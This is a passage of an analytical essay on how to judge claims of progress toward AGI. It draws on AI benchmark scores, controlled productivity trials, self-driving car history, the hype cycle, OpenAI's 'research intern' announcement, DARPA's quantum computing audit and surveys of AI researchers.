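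Mistakes in the test make it harder to compare scores over time. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 48 problems to 43. If 42 per cent of a test's official answers were wrong, a flawless solver could score no more than 58 per cent. Not every error spoils an answer, so the effect was probably smaller. Some of the jump from 38 to 98 per cent may still come from the corrections, but they could not explain a rise from 5 per cent.

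In October 2025 Epoch AI had also estimated how much of FrontierMath's lower tiers the models of the day could solve given many attempts. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of those problems had not been solved in any other run. Epoch put the limit for the models of the day below 70 per cent. More attempts had almost stopped helping, so this was a real plateau for those models, but it didn't limit later ones. A year later, Astra solved nearly all of the harder tier.

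Saturation of Tier 4 shows that AI can solve extremely hard problems with a definite answer. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions deserve years of work, and the people who wrote FrontierMath had already chosen the problems. Epoch AI's newer *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is closer to research because it consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so it has no answer key to leak. AI has solved at least one of them, according to an Epoch announcement quoted by Human Progress. Will Brian, who had rated the problem "moderately interesting", published it as a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019, and they couldn't prove it in several attempts.

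### One model, two scores

ARC Prize designed its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games to test learning more than knowledge. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another.

A harness is the software around a model. It shows the model the state of the game, passes the model's moves back, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see at each step. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories to fit its context window.

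ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
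| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less.

The Standard harness score is better for ranking models because all of them play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since the roughly 500 members of the public who tried the games could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize believes a true AGI should manage with the Standard harness anyway.

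Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had played in the Standard harness and Astra's score came from a different one. (TNW admits that it had printed the comparison itself.) In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score.

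ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more moves than people do. Once the best models work out a game's rules, they play about as efficiently as a person. But ARC Prize had said at the launch that full marks would not prove AGI, and it is now planning tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and AGI. A series that needs a new test each time AI catches up can show that the gap is shrinking, but nobody can tell from the scores how many more tests will be needed.

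### Scores for AGI itself

Passing many tests should be better evidence than passing one, as long as the tests measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do, but often they didn't. The rankings from one well-known test of social bias were closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other tests of bias.

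So ten rising scores may reflect one improvement measured ten times. The rankings can't prove this, because separate abilities can also rise together, just as children's height and vocabulary do.

Several groups have tried to measure the distance to AGI directly. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed five levels. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" systems match at least the median skilled adult. The next two levels require performance at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires a system to outperform everyone. A general system's level depends on how well it performs on most mental tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple programs but only "emerging" overall.

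The levels scheme does not include a test, and it does not specify which tasks should count or how many a system must pass. Two people can therefore accept the scheme and still place the same system at different levels. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replaced the scheme's two-way division between narrow and general systems with five grades of generality.

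*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and measures it with a score out of 100. The score covers ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points and tested with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
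|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Future growth in the total depends heavily on abilities that did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Three such abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacks. The earlier gain of 30 points in about two and a half years came from other abilities that improved quickly, and GPT-5 has nothing left to gain in reading, writing and mathematics. At the earlier rate, the total would be complete by about 2029, but that would require progress in the three abilities that had not improved.

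Critics mostly object to adding the scores together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should get 9 points towards general intelligence for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises averaging. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root instead, a standard way to penalise weak spots, lowers GPT-5's result from 57 per cent to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

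Researchers disagree more deeply about whether workarounds should count. A model that can't store memories can still reread a long record of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the weakness and will fail on jobs that last weeks, whereas Morris and colleagues care only about what a system can do, however it does it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten-part definition leaves choices to the tester, including the conditions for testing memory. A generous tester and a strict one could give the same model quite different totals.

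*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer scheme that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also lists ten abilities, including attention, social understanding and knowledge of one's own limits. It proposes testing each ability with unpublished tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of people the AI beats on each ability. It doesn't combine the results into a total score. So far the only published profiles are of imaginary systems, because good tests for several of the abilities don't exist. The paper also says that researchers still have to show how the abilities relate to performance in real work.

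### Trials with real people and real work

It is hard to show by argument alone that a benchmark result explains how well a system works in use. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines a model that answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm that finds its lawyers do good work with a product built on that model. Both findings may be sound, but the first doesn't explain the second, because the product searches for its own sources and lawyers correct its drafts. Some companies made this mistake when they advertised their legal research software as free of invented facts because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found such errors on more than 17 per cent of queries.

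Researchers can avoid the chain of assumptions by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this experiment that METR ran with 16 developers, who had an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they were working on. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

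The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and after the experiment they still believed they had saved 20 per cent. This misjudgement is a reason to be careful with the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's employees report. The slowdown is less surprising, since models of that period had a time horizon of only about an hour, even on METR's tidier test tasks.

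In a related test, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from the same kind of project. Its code passed the automatic checks on 38 per cent of them, but none of it was good enough to add to the project without more work. The checks covered whether the code ran correctly, while the project's maintainers also wanted documentation, tests and readable code.

METR then repeated the trial with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and the tools of late 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks the true gains were larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. This kind of trial gets harder to run as a tool gets more useful, because fewer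 people will agree to work without it.

In biology, the gap between written tests and physical work was wider. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. In a study that summer, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks involved in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6 per cent).

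The trial had so few successes that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, at which 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the control group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The result rules out a huge benefit from those models, but not a useful one. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer ones.

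According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as they would without AI. People still have to decide what to build, review it and persuade others to want it.

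Trials like these are better evidence about the world than benchmark scores, but their results come late. If a trial takes a year to plan, run and publish, and the time horizons of the best models double every four months, those horizons will be eight times as long when the results appear.

### Self-driving cars

Engineers demonstrated self-driving cars decades before the public could hail one. In 1995 a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich travelled to Denmark and back, driving itself for about 95 per cent of the way. In the same year a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 per cent of a journey across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for vehicles with nobody on board, and the best covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile race the following year.

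These were real achievements, but a successful trip says very little about safety. If a car covers *n* miles without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less often than once in

*n* ÷ 3 miles.

A car that fails once in 44 miles has about a 5 per cent chance of finishing the desert race. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once in 500,000 miles, so the car would fail roughly 10,000 times as often as they crash.

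Deaths are even rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated from this rate that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

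Most of the difficulty comes from situations that are individually rare but common as a group. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and a car encounters each kind once in ten million miles. It will encounter some odd event every 1,000 miles. Even when the software can handle half of the kinds, the car will encounter one it can't handle every 2,000 miles. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona failed to handle one such event, and hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but American investigators found that the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

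Companies had meanwhile been announcing dates:

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Its sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Tesla, 2016 | A car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars for ride services by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
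| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Driverless cars were still about 25 years away in 1995, though that year's drives could have made them seem nearly ready. By 2021, people in Phoenix had been riding in them for months, so anyone who concluded from the missed dates that they would never come was already wrong. Google missed its own date by only three years. Most of the companies that set dates failed, but only one had to succeed for driverless cars to arrive.

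Waymo succeeded partly by choosing an easier goal. Its cars keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, carry expensive sensors, and can get advice from staff in a control centre when they are stuck. Limiting the area removes many of the rare situations, and the staff help with some of the others. In February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and hoped to reach a million by the end of the year. Baidu's service in China had reported about 250,000 a week the previous autumn. These numbers are large for a technology that many people had given up on, but Uber arranges more than 35 million trips a day.

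By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This is much stronger evidence than any demonstration, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the distance is less than half of what Kalra and Paddock's standard for deaths requires. There is still no car that can drive itself everywhere and in all weather.

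New rare situations also appear as the service grows. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to the control centre to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that some stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Testing a single car at dark junctions, even for years, might not have revealed this problem.

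## Company promises, investment and independent audits

Most of the companies that set dates for driverless cars missed them. But a promise can change the chance of success by bringing in investors, engineers and partners. That makes a company's promise harder to interpret than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

### How promises work

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how technological promises become obligations in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Engineers say that a new technique could do something valuable. If funders believe them, they provide money and time and expect results in return. The engineers then have to do what they said could be done, and rival laboratories feel they must try as well.

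Computer chips are the best-known case of a trend that continued partly because companies expected it to. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, a trend that became known as Moore's law. By the 1990s chipmakers and their suppliers were drawing up shared roadmaps of the equipment they would need to keep to that rate. A supplier could start work on a machine years before anyone could use it, because its customers were planning for the same date. Each company tried to keep up because it expected the others to.

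Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006) reviewed research on expectations about technology in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* and found that shared expectations attract money, give work legitimacy and coordinate people in different organisations. The most confident people are not always the best informed. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance, found that the people who built the systems were often less sure of them than the managers who relied on them.

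In AI, the promise of superintelligent machines itself gives people a reason to build them quickly. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that such machines would give their owners so great an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. Anyone who believes this has a motive to invest, and if the machines are possible, the investment brings them nearer. But Vinge had also written ten years earlier that the outcome was more certain than the technical process that would lead to it. Competition can bring money and effort to a goal without supplying a method for reaching it.

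A promise can improve a project's chances and still be badly wrong. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of success, and its founder's promise of certain success attracts enough money to raise that to 25 per cent. The promise more than doubled the chance, but the project will still probably fail. Where the obstacle is physical, money may hardly change the odds. For example, no amount of investment would have let a rocket pack carry enough fuel for a half-hour flight.

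### The hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner has published a chart called the hype cycle since 1995. It shows expectations of a new technology rising to a peak, falling into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbing slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The chart is popular with managers, partly because it seems to explain both excitement and disappointment.

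Real technologies often don't follow Gartner's hype cycle. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reviewed the academic work and found that attempts to fit the curve to real cases gave inconsistent results. The venture investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016, which contained more than 200 technologies. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and he found just a handful that had moved through a reasonable part of the cycle. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

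These counts depend on judgement, since someone has to decide what is a technology and when excitement has turned to disappointment. They also cover only technologies that had already attracted attention. Still, most disappointing technologies seem not to recover, so supporters can't assume that disappointment is just a stage before success. Nor can critics treat hype alone as a sign that a technology will fail, since railways and the internet were heavily hyped and succeeded. Hype is evidence of failure only if failures attract more of it than successes do.

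Work on a technology can continue even after its progress disappoints people. Ruef and Markard (2010), in *What happens after a hype?*, studied fuel cells that supply buildings with heat and power. Media attention and expectations fell sharply after a peak around 2001, but companies and researchers largely carried on. They were less hopeful about the near future but still believed that fuel cells would matter in the long run.

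### What investment shows

Investors don't need to believe that a project will probably succeed in order to back it. If success would return 20 times the stake, an investor breaks even on average at a 5 per cent chance of success. At 100 times the stake, a 1 per cent chance is enough. Investment seems better evidence than talk because investors put money behind their opinions, but the more valuable they think AGI would be, the less their investment shows about how likely they think it is.

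Investors also copy each other. If one fund studies a company and nine others follow it, the ten investments provide little more evidence than one. Ten funds that each studied the company separately would provide ten pieces of evidence, but an outsider usually sees only how many funds invested.

Investment can also help a technology even when it is poor evidence of future profits. Many people lost money on British railway shares in the 1840s, but the companies built much of the network. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid more optical fibre than they could sell, and several went bankrupt, but internet companies later used the cables. For a path claim, it is useful to know what the money will buy. Funding for a larger fusion magnet, unlike general enthusiasm for fusion, addresses a known obstacle.

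### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

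OpenAI defined its "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

The announcement includes these figures for OpenAI's own research staff:

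| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of coding agents by the median researcher | more than $600 at customer prices | Whether the work was useful |
| Running time of agents | 3.1 workdays for every human workday | How much a person would have done in that time |
| Experiments per active experimenter | highest since January 2025, when tracking began | How much came from having more computing power |
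| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours and that agents completed | over half needed human intervention | How much the person contributed |

Most of these numbers measure activity. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress still adds a workday to the second row, and a wasteful agent adds more to the first row than an efficient one. OpenAI similarly warns that such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as fast as they do.

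Success rates are closer to what the definition describes. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may make the results look better than they are. Suppose agents succeed at 70 per cent of 60 tasks with a clear outcome and 30 per cent of the 40 tasks left out. The published rate would be 70 per cent, but the rate across all 100 tasks would be 54 per cent.

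The definition also includes no success rate. A system that completed one in ten three-day tasks, with a person correcting it, could meet it, so OpenAI's claim is easy to believe but not very informative. OpenAI did publish some unflattering results, including the frequent interventions and that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents do.

Outsiders can test OpenAI's released models on research tasks, but they can't inspect the staff's working sessions, check the AI judge's decisions or see how much each intervention helped. METR had much closer access at Anthropic.

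OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), but it gives no test for whether the goal has been met. If the intern can handle tasks of three working days and that length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 14 weeks of work by March 2028. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the system can choose a good question, a kind of planning that agents rarely did in 2026. OpenAI could make its next announcement easier to check by publishing the task types, success rate and limit on human help now, and asking somebody else to run the test.

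### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA has organised an outside audit of quantum computing. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so easily disturbed that a large machine would need to be fault-tolerant, meaning that it detects and corrects its own errors as it runs. DARPA wants to find out whether any company can, by 2033, build a fault-tolerant quantum computer that is worth more than it costs.

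The initiative began in July 2024 and grew out of two earlier programmes, one on what a perfect quantum computer would be good for and the other on whether anyone could build a large one. Joe Altepeter, the physicist who ran the initiative until 2026, said in DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024) that its "opening position" was scepticism. His team would tell companies that their designs probably wouldn't work, then listen to the evidence and check it. He had a reputation inside DARPA for rejecting quantum proposals, and said in Breaking Defense's *DARPA 'quantum skeptic' challenges industry* that he had measured his success by how much public money he saved.

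The audit has three stages:

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Expected length | Maximum payment per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the concept is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | The research plan and its risks | about 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Whether the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | about 36 months | $300 million |

Applicants send a short written proposal, and the promising ones then meet the evaluators in person. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) gives new applicants an hour to present their case, followed by two hours of questions.

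In Stage A, a company describes a complete machine. Stoutimore (2025), in *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, explains how DARPA assesses that description. Evaluators grade 50 items, covering the machine's parts, how it would work, and the company's methods, on a five-step scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Some items are dull but important, such as the supply chain, the cost analysis and the connections between components. Separate teams check the physics and estimate how useful the machine would be. Near the end, the evaluators explain the design back to the company as they understand it, which ought to expose any misunderstanding.

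Stage B covers the company's plan for building that machine, including prototypes that would show the company had reduced the risks. DARPA (2025) says it wants to know whether companies can "go the distance" and not just meet next year's milestones. Up to $5 million of the payment is for common tasks, and up to $10 million is for preparing for Stage C.

In Stage C, government teams test components and prototypes and assess the final design. DARPA's payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing the machine. This is a sensible way to use investment as evidence, because a company that has to pay at least half the cost has less reason to enter only for the grant. The investment doesn't prove that the design will work.

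By October 2026 DARPA had evaluated more than 20 organisations. Six were in Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Another seven were in Stage B, and two, including Google, were in Stage A.

### From scepticism to "more likely than not"

DARPA became more confident as the audit went on. After the first companies entered Stage A in 2025, Altepeter told SIGNAL Media's *New DARPA Initiative Challenges the Creation of Operational Quantum Computers* that he wasn't confident any of them would get through Stage C. That November, DARPA wrote in *Stage B Selection* (2025) that several companies, one or none might succeed. Micah Stoutimore took over from Altepeter in March 2026 and announced that someone now seemed likely to succeed. By October, DARPA estimated that at least one company would "more likely than not" be able to build a useful machine by 2033.

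DARPA bases its verdict on the fact that the companies face different obstacles. They make qubits from trapped ions, single atoms, silicon, light and superconducting circuits, so a problem that stops one design may not affect another. This is the argument from alternative routes. If 15 companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54 per cent. DARPA could therefore hold its view and still believe that each company on its list will probably fail.

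The companies all face the same obstacle of finding work that a quantum computer can do at a profit. DARPA says that for most proposed uses, nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computers. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that ordinary computers will do the same work more cheaply. If each company's 5 per cent chance of success applies only when that doesn't happen, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 54 to 38 per cent. A goal in dollars also leaves room for dispute about value, because DARPA expects companies to propose their own ways of calculating it.

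The verdict would be more useful if it gave a probability. "More likely than not" could mean 51 per cent or 80 per cent, so a reader in 2033 will have trouble judging how good the estimate was.

### What access allows, and what outsiders can't see

Outside experts can read a company's papers and roadmap, but DARPA's evaluators can also see unpublished data, designs and prototypes. By July 2025 there were more than 290 evaluators from 11 partner organisations, equivalent to about 138 full-time staff. They sign confidentiality and conflict-of-interest agreements, and if an organisation is an evaluator, DARPA may refuse to fund it as a competitor. Companies agree to the scrutiny because they get money, expert criticism and, if they convince DARPA, a supporter inside the government.

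Judging the path takes more expertise than judging today's machines. Altepeter told TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'* that each kind of quantum computer needs its own measures of success, which is why many programmes stick to one or two kinds. Scott Simpkins, who led an evaluation team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the pilot programme, compared deciding what to measure to a first trip to the Moon, when people setting out don't yet know what "on track" looks like (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). His team had to develop performance targets before it could hold anyone to them.

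DARPA shares its findings with other government agencies but keeps the detailed evidence from the public. That secrecy became a problem in June 2026, when *Nature* published a critique of Microsoft by the physicist Henry Legg. Microsoft is trying to make topological qubits, which should have fewer errors because they depend on an unusual state of matter. Legg argued that Microsoft hadn't demonstrated the basic physics for even one such qubit. He told Scientific American that the company's plan for a practical machine by 2029 was not credible. *Nature* published Microsoft's rebuttal alongside the critique.

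Microsoft also pointed out in its defense that DARPA had examined its public and private results and moved it into the final phase. PostQuantum's *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, a consultant's analysis, objects that this treats entering an evaluation as passing it. The objection is right, because outsiders can't tell whether DARPA's evaluators saw convincing data or simply thought the idea worth testing.

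The stage a company has reached doesn't show how good its hardware is either. Microsoft and PsiQuantum entered Stage C early because they had taken part in the pilot programme, which looked for approaches that few others were studying. According to PostQuantum, that programme dropped Atom Computing, which already had a working machine, and kept two companies that had never publicly shown an error-corrected qubit on their own hardware. Atom Computing later joined the main initiative and reached Stage C in October 2026. Meanwhile, Microsoft was working with Atom Computing to deliver a machine to Denmark by early 2027 that uses atoms rather than topological qubits. The technology a company chooses for its next customer may be better evidence of its confidence than the size of its research budget.

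A company's absence from DARPA's public list doesn't necessarily mean it was rejected, because the list also leaves out companies that have finished one stage and are waiting for a contract for the next.

Another difficulty is that DARPA pays the companies it judges. Altepeter said that the initiative might cost more than a billion dollars over five years, but that DARPA would spend nothing if no proposal was good enough. Since positive findings make the programme grow, the people running it have some reason to reach them. DARPA limits how long managers stay, which reduces their personal incentive, but this also meant that Altepeter, the founding sceptic, was leaving just as the agency announced its more hopeful view. He had become less sceptical by then, so the new view needn't be a result of his departure.

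A company can turn a favourable audit into another promise. In its announcement, IonQ, whose shares trade on the New York exchange, quoted its chief executive calling its entry into Stage C a "significant vote of confidence". It also put the contract's potential value at $300 million, most of which depends on later funding decisions. As van Lente would expect, investors who respond to that figure will give IonQ more means to succeed before the tests have produced a result.

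Nobody will know until about 2033 whether DARPA's estimate was right. Four of the six companies had only just begun Stage C when DARPA gave it. The Vanguard USA quotes Stoutimore as saying that Stage C is when the work moves "from plans to proof", so the estimate rests largely on plans, supported by some prototype data. It is still better evidence than a company's own roadmap, because people looking for mistakes have examined the plans.

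### Technology readiness levels

Governments more often use a simpler scale. NASA began to develop technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the current version runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 3, they have shown by experiment or analysis that the critical idea works. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and level 9 requires a finished system that has worked in actual use.

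Technology readiness levels help managers avoid relying on immature technologies. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office studied how 23 technologies had been incorporated into new products and weapons. Projects that waited until a technology was mature were better placed to meet their cost and schedule targets.

A readiness level measures how far a technology has come, but not how hard the next level will be. The Bell Rocket Belt was close to the top of the scale for 21-second flights, but it was near the bottom for a half-hour commute and stayed there. Because readiness depends on the task, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, rate each AI technology at several degrees of generality. For example, a car that drives itself in one mapped city is much closer to ready than one that can drive itself anywhere.

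Atom Computing's working machine would also have ranked above Microsoft's contested qubits on readiness levels. In its pilot, DARPA looked for designs with a plausible and neglected route to a much larger machine, and ranked the two in the opposite order. Readiness matters more to someone buying a computer next year, while someone judging whether a technology is on a path to a goal also needs a list of the remaining obstacles.

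### What an audit of an AGI claim would need

An auditor of an AGI company would have to start with the definition of AGI. OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work", so the auditor could choose a representative set of occupations, sample their tasks, and set a success rate and a maximum cost before testing. Someone other than the company should make these choices. Under ARC Prize's definition, the auditor would compare how quickly the system learns with how quickly people learn.

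The company would then describe the complete system it expects to build, as quantum companies do in Stage A. "A larger version of our current model" would be acceptable only if the company could explain why a larger version would learn from experience, stay reliable for weeks and plan its own work. For each missing ability, the auditor would want a proposed method, the evidence for it, and a prototype that could show by a stated date that the method had failed. A company relying on a future invention wouldn't be making a path claim.

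An auditor testing the plan would need access to unreleased models, training records, failed experiments and forecasts of computing power. The auditor should also run private tests, some lasting months, to see whether the system learns on the job. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which shows that a company will let outsiders investigate at length. But METR was studying the speed of AI research, and an audit of the path to AGI would need more people and a wider range of skills. It would also need experts who neither work for the companies nor own shares in them, and such experts may be hard to find in AI.

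DARPA's timetable would be too slow for an AGI audit. Stages A and B take 18 months, and AI companies replace their best models several times in that period. Auditors would have to follow the company's plan continuously and revise their verdict whenever a prototype succeeded or failed.

An AGI auditor would still have less theory to work with than DARPA has for quantum computing. Quantum researchers can estimate how many qubits and operations a calculation requires, so DARPA can compare a design with a target. Stoutimore presents such estimates for problems that include new rocket fuels and corrosion-resistant materials. AGI has no such target. If an auditor found that a company had no credible answer to a known obstacle, that would be strong evidence against its claim to be on a path to AGI. Even if the company had a credible answer to every known obstacle, the auditor couldn't be sure that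 there were no others.

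## Surveys, panels and forecasting tournaments

Nobody has audited an AGI company's plan as thoroughly as DARPA audits quantum computers, so anyone who wants an expert opinion on AGI usually has to ask experts directly. AI Impacts, the group that collected the records of stalled technologies, has been surveying researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal since 2016. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed between rounds, so the answers can be compared.

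In the most recent round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026.

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. AI Impacts asks a separate group when machines could take over every occupation. These are the dates by which the researchers, taken together, gave a 50 per cent chance:

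| Round | Researchers | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, so few researchers need to have chosen 2042 themselves. Three who put the chance by 2042 at 95, 50 and 5 per cent would produce the same date as three who all said 50. The date also depends on the method of summarising. In the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for automating all occupations was 100 years, but averaging the curves gave about 120.

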